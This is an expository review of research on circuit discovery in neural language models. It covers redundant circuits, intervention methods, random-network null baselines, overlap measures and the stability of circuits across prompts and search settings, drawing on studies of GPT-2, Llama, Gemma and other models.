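*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a proof for a network with two internal nodes. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Ablating a node sets it to 0. These are the outputs of the four possible circuits:

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
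| A and B (the full model) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for X = 0 and X = 1 show the results of the usual test of sufficiency. Three circuits pass, and two of them, A alone and B alone, have a single node, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie. Any other rule that treats the two nodes alike must also give both circuits the same score, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

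The remaining columns show the outputs when researchers force one node to 1 while the input is 0. The full model outputs 1 whichever node they force. A circuit in which that node is ablated still outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the model every time, so these interventions single out one circuit, but it isn't minimal. Wang and colleagues' completeness test uses the same logic but removes nodes instead of forcing them to a value.

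The interventions to try are easy to identify in this network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding them in a large network as an open problem, because a redundant route may matter only in some contexts.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Which intervention reveals a node depends on how later parts of the model combine its output with other nodes' outputs. Suppose nodes A and B both output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both nodes output 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if either does, and an ADDER gate outputs their sum.

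Researchers can change one node in two ways. Noising starts from the original prompt and gives the node its corrupted value. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and gives the node its original value. The gates respond differently:

| Gate | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising one branch of an OR gate has no effect because the other branch keeps the output at 1, so noising misses both branches. Denoising finds them but misses both branches of an AND gate. Using both methods finds every branch in the table and identifies the gate. Searches that ablate one node at a time tend to miss redundant copies because they use noising.

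Combining the methods can still fail when one gate feeds another. Suppose the right answer requires node C together with either A or B, much as in Niels and Iván's toy model. Corrupting A on the original prompt doesn't change the answer because B is still active, and restoring A on the corrupted prompt doesn't change it because C is still missing. Measuring the OR gate's output instead of the final answer would reveal both branches.

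### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to test a huge number of explanations. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Many of these presumably contain smaller circuits that are also always right, so fewer than 85 would be minimal. But the researchers report that, in their experiments, preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow the options to one.

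They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. An assignment counted as valid if it was consistent with the neuron's activations and with the gates assigned to earlier neurons. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

This number partly reflects how much freedom the test allows. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it outputs 0, 1 or 2. It looks like an OR gate if researchers count outputs above 0.5 as "on", and like an AND gate if they set the threshold at 1.5. Both labels are consistent with the activations, so some of the interpretations may be different simplifications of the same computation.

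Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could implement them. A match passed if it predicted how changing those neurons' activations would change the network's output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. Interventions answered the question in the two-copy network because they were used to compare all the candidates. When researchers test only their preferred explanation, a perfect score doesn't rule out others.

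When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so the results don't show which effect would be stronger.

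### Comparing explanations with those from random networks

When many explanations pass a test, passing it is weaker evidence for any one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. The paper compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs.

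It recommends comparing every finding with a null, a version of the network that lacks the proposed mechanism. For example, researchers could run the same search on B copies of the network with randomised weights and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, p is 1/21 (0.048) if none of them scores at least as high as the real network, and 3/21 (0.14) if two do. For a circuit, the score could be its faithfulness at a fixed size.

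The paper demonstrates this with probes instead of circuits. Probes trained on BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but they weren't reliably better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives random processing.

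Drori's nonsense task tests whether the mask can create a behaviour the model lacks, and randomising the weights tests whether the circuit depends on anything the model learned. Neither null test gives a reason to prefer one of two redundant copies of a circuit, because both copies are real. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well.

### Two circuits for IOI

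Nobody can test every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP to select edges and added a penalty for reusing edges from circuits it had already found. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits that look equally good:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
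| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined set. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On grammar and Python documentation tasks, each pair of circuits shared 5% to 11% of its combined set.

The circuits share most of their nodes, however. Each uses around 70% of the model's nodes, and the shared nodes make up 64% of all nodes used by any circuit. The result is therefore more about how information travels between components than about which components take part.

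Bhaskar and colleagues found much more overlap between the circuits that Edge Pruning produced with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because Edge Pruning is trained to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, which limits the choice of edges. When they trained it only to choose the right name, the overlap between the least similar circuits fell from 34% to 6%. Even ACDC, which uses no random numbers, gave different circuits when they changed the order in which it tested the heads within each layer.

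The two IOI circuits are not independent copies like A and B in the OR network. Removing the first lowered the model's accuracy to 46.2%, whereas an independent second circuit would have kept working. The second circuit may depend on some of the 96 shared edges, or other parts of the model may disrupt it once the first is gone. DiscoGP's training objective also makes such a drop more likely, because its completeness term rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail.

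### The edges that every circuit kept

Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search 20 times, penalising edges from earlier circuits. Together, the circuits contained 7,382 different edges, and only 11 were in all of them. Chen and colleagues present this small overlap as evidence against a common core, but 20 random circuits, each with about 3% of the model's edges, would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges also appeared in every circuit despite the penalty on reusing them, and with these edges alone the model gave the right name on more than 90% of prompts.

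Three of these edges were enough for an accuracy of 86.7%. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and then to the output. Nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it must give every token the same weight, like the head in Drori's pronoun circuit. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as one that lowers the logits of names it attends to. The wrong name appears twice in an IOI prompt and the right name once, so the head probably lowers the wrong name's logit more. If so, the three-edge circuit solves the task by a kind of counting and doesn't need the S-inhibition heads.

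The researchers then tested whether other circuits could work without these edges. When they forbade all three, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy for IOI as a whole. It did find accurate circuits when they split the prompts by which name came first. They conclude that even these edges are dispensable, but each of those circuits had to handle only one of the two name orders.

In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is hard to explain, because removing one edge already breaks the chain. The model must depend on these edges in some way that the three-edge circuit doesn't capture.

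### A proof that low-overlap circuits exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a logit. The first and last edges together contribute 5, and so do the middle two, although these pairs have no edge in common. The proof extends this idea to large models:

1. Each edge adds a fixed amount to each output on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions.
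2. Divide the possible outputs into small cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell, and their outputs differ by at most δ.
3. If a cell contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one of them, it must contain two circuits with low overlap.
4. Suppose the full model gives its chosen answer a logit at least γ above every other. A circuit whose logits all differ from the model's by less than γ/2 must choose the same answer. If both circuits meet this condition, they are equally accurate.

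The counting shows only that the two circuits are close to each other, and both could differ from the full model in the same way. The theorem assumes that they match the model closely enough, and this assumption most needs explaining.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this graph, which gives roughly 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of 1,000 edges. The proof guarantees that two of these circuits share at most 5% of their combined edges only if there are fewer than about 10²² cells. With 100 prompts and only ten possible values for each prompt's logit difference, there are 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Low-overlap circuits can still exist in this case, and the experiments found some, but the proof doesn't guarantee them.

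The first step's assumption is also questionable. It treats the model as linear near its normal activity and leaves out normalisation, even though pruning removes about 97% of the edges. Drori's results show that normalisation can greatly amplify what remains.

The paper attributes the existence of multiple circuits for a task to superposition, but the proof requires only that the edges' contributions are additive. It would also apply to a model without superposition, in which every feature had its own neuron.

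### Which of 12 neurons matter?

A smaller study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), tests the question on neurons. It follows up on a result from Goodfire, an interpretability company, which had shown that removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could produce it. He used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which is few enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

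One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz also asked who the main character was, copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from that prompt into the original one, and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". He did this for up to 11 similar questions per model:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Fewest neurons needed | Questions where two separate groups each changed it |
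|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never changed the answer. Separate groups were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer's logit led by less than 4, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

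The limit of 12 neurons may be enough to explain the pattern. Suppose the neurons are equally interchangeable in two cases, and each shifts the logit difference by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so the 12 contain three separate groups. If the lead is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and 12 can't contain two separate groups of eight.

The selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same question but little effect on other questions. Copying in activations from a different question also reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer rather than supplying "Simba".

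In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Like the constant node in the variable-type example, these neurons output nearly the same values whichever country the question was about.

These groups are enough to change an answer while the rest of the model keeps running. Yavuz didn't test whether they could produce the answer alone, so they don't count as circuits in the sense of the earlier sections. Several neurons may contribute to the same signal, so finding separate groups doesn't mean the model has several mechanisms.

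### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can differ in their edges and still work the same way. The OR network has two circuits that use the same method, which is to copy the input. Makou and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The main task was to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. After "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", the model should predict "D". To find separate circuits for rare and common words, ACDC was run three times per model on each of five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed set). Across five models, this gave 75 circuits.

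The circuits for copying words from different frequency bands had different edges, and the circuits for rarer words were larger. Much of the variation in edges comes from the search, since repeating it within one band also gave different edges. The differences between circuits are therefore not enough to show that the models copy rare and common words differently. Edges found only in one band's circuit also helped with words from the other bands, and internal activations were interchangeable between bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

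To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six models, and the same analysis detected differences in the structure and function of their circuits.

The conclusion applies to components and their connections. The researchers did not test whether frequency bands differ at particular token positions or in the features inside a component. They could also have missed a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band if it was smaller than about one to three percentage points.

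How they ran the circuits also affected the result. Many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing edges, even those the search removed. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid most of the differences between circuits.

Chen and colleagues' findings partly fit this picture. Their 20 IOI circuits shared few edges, but these included a small set that did most of the task. However, their three-edge circuit probably uses a different method from the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described. Exchanging activations between the two large IOI circuits, as Makou and colleagues did between frequency bands, would help show whether the two use the same method.

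## Whether a circuit holds across prompts and belongs to its task

The phrase "the IOI circuit" implies that the model uses the same parts on every IOI prompt, and that these parts are specific to IOI. A test of sufficiency on one set of prompts establishes neither claim. A circuit can pass because it combines parts that the model needs for different prompts, though each prompt requires only some of them. It can also consist largely of parts that the model needs for almost any text. Researchers check both claims by comparing circuits between prompts or between tasks, so they first need a way to measure overlap.

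### What counts as a high overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-node circuits with 10 nodes in common contain 30 different nodes, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

Whether 0.33 is high depends on how many nodes the search could choose from. Two random 20-node circuits from a model with N nodes share 20 × 20 / N nodes on average:

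| Nodes in the model | Shared by chance | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The baseline should therefore use random circuits of the same sizes, drawn from the same candidates. If the search favours one type of node, the random circuits should also have the same mix of types. For example, Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 whole-layer MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found 24-node circuits in this model that typically contained 20 to 24 of the MLP blocks. Two circuits with 22 MLP blocks each must share at least 18 of them, whatever their tasks. Random 24-node circuits drawn from all 234 components would share only two or three nodes on average, which would make this unavoidable overlap look remarkable.

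### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of the ARC science exam benchmark.

For each task, they scored every node on 1,000 prompts, using either integrated gradients or RelP. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (about 230,000 to 350,000). In the main experiments, each prompt's circuit is the top-scoring 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit is every node that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then measured three things:

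- **Consistency** is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 nodes and 15 are in the task's circuit, the share is 75%.
- **Necessity** compares the damage from ablating the task's circuit with the damage from ablating a control, a random set of outside nodes with the same size and mix of types. If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 80% without the control and 35% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5.
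- **The specificity gap** is the drop in accuracy on a task when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate each of the other five tasks' circuits. If these drops are 60 and 58 percentage points, the gap is 2.

They measured accuracy on 200 new prompts per task and set ablated nodes to zero. These are the median consistency and the averages for the other two measures:

| Nodes | Scoring method | Consistency | Necessity | Specificity gap |
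|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but not specific to their task, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. Mean ablation gave the same pattern. Li and Subramani tested the circuits only by removing them, so the results don't show whether any of them could perform the task alone.

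### How much of the consistency is real

Some of the high consistency comes from the small number of MLP blocks. If each prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 22 random blocks and two random heads, every block would appear in about 85% of the circuits and so qualify for the task's circuit. Consistency would then be 22/24, or 92%, compared with measured values of 91% to 100% for this model. The search does consistently select MLP blocks over heads, but this is little evidence of how the model does any one task.

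With integrated gradients, the addition circuits in both Llama models contain all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a control with the same mix of component types. The necessity scores for these circuits may therefore be too high.

For neurons, the low figure may understate how much the prompts have in common. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, so even 4% is far above chance. The measure also counts every neuron equally. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons and the task circuits average about 2,200, but ablating those 2,200 still causes much of the damage on most tasks. The remaining neurons may differ between prompts because they handle particular words, or because their scores are mostly noise.

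Consistency also doesn't show that a model can do the task. Li and Subramani followed the components of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with published training checkpoints, through its training. Consistency was highest within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model still scored close to chance on most of the tasks.

### What "the circuit for a task" claims

If ablating the IOI circuit harms addition as much as ablating the addition circuit does, "the addition circuit" is a misleading name. The model may need those parts for addition, but only because they support its computation in general.

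Li and Subramani found such general parts in Llama 3.2 3B. The circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, made up of 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to whatever mattered in the prompt, such as digits in addition and names in IOI.

Comparing two related tasks can't show whether their circuits overlap because the tasks share a method or because both circuits include these general parts. Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and interpreted this as a shared algorithm. They may be right, but researchers also need to compare IOI with an unrelated task, because some heads may be in every circuit.

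A model can have parts dedicated to a task even when the gap is small. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will also probably fail at every task, which makes the gap close to zero whatever the circuits contain. When circuits contained only 1% of the components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

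Li and Subramani found that removing the components a circuit shares with another task did not reliably leave components specific to its own. They tested components that appeared in every prompt's circuit for one task but not in the corresponding set for another. The result was clear only for addition, where ablating these components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other tasks, ablating the supposedly exclusive components damaged performance elsewhere about as much as on that task, or more.

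The circuits also depend heavily on the scoring method. For heads and MLP blocks, circuits found by integrated gradients and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average for circuits found by integrated gradients for two different tasks.

### The same test with latents

Sparse autoencoder latents might combine the strengths of both kinds of node, since each is meant to represent a single feature. To test this, Li and Subramani used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. They inserted 26 autoencoders into Gemma 2 2B, one after each layer, with 425,984 latents in total, and held the error terms fixed as Marks and colleagues do. Most latents are inactive on any given prompt, so only roughly 10,700 to 31,100 had a score, and each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of these.

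| Nodes in Gemma 2 2B | Average consistency | Specificity gap, share of intact accuracy | Average circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Latents | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Circuits made of latents were a tenth of the size, with about the same specificity and necessity. They were also more consistent, though most of that improvement came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. Circuits made of components were still far more consistent, at 91% or higher on every task, but they had no specificity gap.

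Feature splitting is one possible reason for the low consistency, since it would give different prompts different narrow latents. Larger dictionaries split features more, but with four times as many latents, consistency stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell slightly on addition. The error terms are another limitation, because ablating latents doesn't remove the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In one layer, that part was 53% of the variance.

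On IOI, ablating the 256 latents in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each prompt's own circuit made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template and that the latents selecting the name differ from prompt to prompt. This fits the earlier finding that latents represent each name separately while a name mover head can copy any name. The heads may do the same thing on every prompt even though the latents differ.

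### How stable a circuit is when the prompts change

Most studies average each node's or edge's effect over many prompts instead of finding a circuit for each prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines how reliable those averages are. It measures the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts by replacing the edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. The tasks were IOI and completing a date range with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

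This variation matters most for edges near the cutoff. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and only one can enter the circuit. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, the averages over 100 prompts rank the wrong edge higher about 8% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. With a standard deviation of 0.15, this rises to 32%. A circuit with many borderline edges will therefore change from one set of prompts to the next, even if its strongest edges stay the same.

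To measure these changes, Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling. They drew 100 samples of prompts with replacement, each as large as the original set, so some prompts appeared several times in a sample and about 37% were missing. They used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each sample, then compared every pair of circuits. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

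| Model | Task | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Later year | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The overlaps are all far above chance, because most of these circuits have at most a few dozen edges out of tens of thousands. Replacing a few edges in such small circuits also changes the index a lot. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share five edges overlap by only 5/9, or 0.56. The perfect score for verb agreement in GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks, since the circuit appears to consist of a single edge.

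The Llama circuits for IOI and verb agreement give a different answer from the model on most prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. The GPT-2 result for IOI is better evidence, because those circuits usually match the model's answer and are still unstable.

The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56 with resampling, 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But the circuits also differed in quality, so the comparison isn't only about stability. For IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the error was 0.66 with resampling and about 0.15 in the other two tests.

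### How stable a circuit is when the settings change

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect in some cases. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of integrated gradients gave a 28-edge circuit and another gave a 10-edge circuit. The versions differed in whether they summed scores across prompts or took their median, and in whether replacement activations were averages or came from paired prompts. The two circuits had nearly the same error, 0.19 and 0.20, but shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Because the circuits differ in size, their overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36.

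The circuits still had a common core. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small while varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, whereas random circuits of similar size would together have included thousands. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure counts all edges equally and could miss a core that stays the same while other edges change.

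They recommend that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and report both the average overlap and how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the overlap is above 0.8. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, report how changing them affects the results, and test more than one way of corrupting the prompts.

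### When the comparison rule decides the answer

A fixed overlap threshold such as 0.8 doesn't account for overlap by chance, which can be a serious problem for large circuits. Sheng and Fu ran the same search twice on one model with 75% of its weights at zero, and the most important groups of connections overlapped by about 0.8. Random choices from the same candidates would have overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

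Sheng and Fu's models predict tactics, the commands that advance a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Four tasks need a single logical rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. Five combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu trained models at five levels of sparsity, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights set to zero, and with three random seeds for each level. After ordinary training, they improved the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

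The extracted circuits are of three kinds. The core circuit contains only MLP neurons and attention output channels, chosen by a learned mask that preserves the correct tactic. The support graph adds the channels through which these parts read, route and write information. The pruning graph is the smallest circuit found whose loss stays within a chosen limit.

Sheng and Fu tested whether the dense and 75% sparse models used the same attention heads by counting the connections through each head and comparing the top ten. The average overlap was 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a baseline of heads drawn at random from the observed top tens, so the result looked highly significant. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by their position in the list. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

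For example, if 50 heads tie for first place in both models, taking the first ten in the list gives identical sets and an overlap of 1. Taking ten of the tied heads at random from each model gives about two shared heads and an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. The random baseline didn't account for this effect because it didn't use the same tie-breaking rule.

The choice of baseline also changed the result for groups of connections defined by layer, component type and role in the single-rule circuits. The observed overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.126 for random groups, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). A baseline that favoured high-scoring groups, as the real selection does, gave an overlap of 0.155, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.32).

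Even if the overlap really is low, that wouldn't show that the two models work differently. Swapping heads within a layer doesn't change what a network computes, so two separately trained models may use the same method in heads with different numbers.

### Which models have the smaller circuits?

Sheng and Fu also compared circuit sizes in models that had different training before the reinforcement learning. One group had seen single-rule proofs, one had seen combined proofs, and one had started with single rules and moved on to the full mix. The ranking depended on which circuit they measured:

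| Circuit | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | Single rules | Combined | Full mix |
| Pruning graph, loss of 0.04 | Full mix | Single rules | Combined |
| Pruning graph, loss of 0.08 to 0.20 | Single rules | Full mix | Combined |

Repeating the search for the core circuit, or changing how the pruning graph represented queries and keys, did not alter the ranking within any row. A researcher could therefore replicate any one of these rankings and still reach a conclusion that does not hold for another kind of circuit. The ranking at a loss of 0.04 is the least reliable, because only 30% of the pruning searches reached that target.

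The core circuits in these models contained 51% to 78% of the candidate nodes on average, so they were far from minimal. Two random circuits that each contain 70% of the nodes have an overlap of about 0.54.

Large circuits can also suffice for tasks they weren't chosen for. In a separate test on proofs that combine rules, Sheng and Fu kept only the core circuits for each rule involved, which preserved 93% of the dense model's target predictions. Core circuits for the wrong rules preserved 77%, and random circuits of the same size preserved 30%. The correct rules matter, but most of what the circuits preserve seems common to all the tasks, such as the format of a tactic.

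The nodes that belonged only to a combined task's circuit were more specific. In the 75% sparse model, ablating them reduced accuracy on the five combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This separation is clearer than what Li and Subramani found for most of their tasks, perhaps because these nodes are single neurons and channels instead of whole blocks. However, the sets contained 3,080 to 20,509 nodes, and in the other models Sheng and Fu tested, ablating them often had little or no effect.

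Sheng and Fu recommend that anyone who reports a circuit state which kind it is, how they defined its nodes, and what rule and threshold they used to select them. Anyone who makes a claim about overlap should also specify how they handled ties and which random baseline they used.
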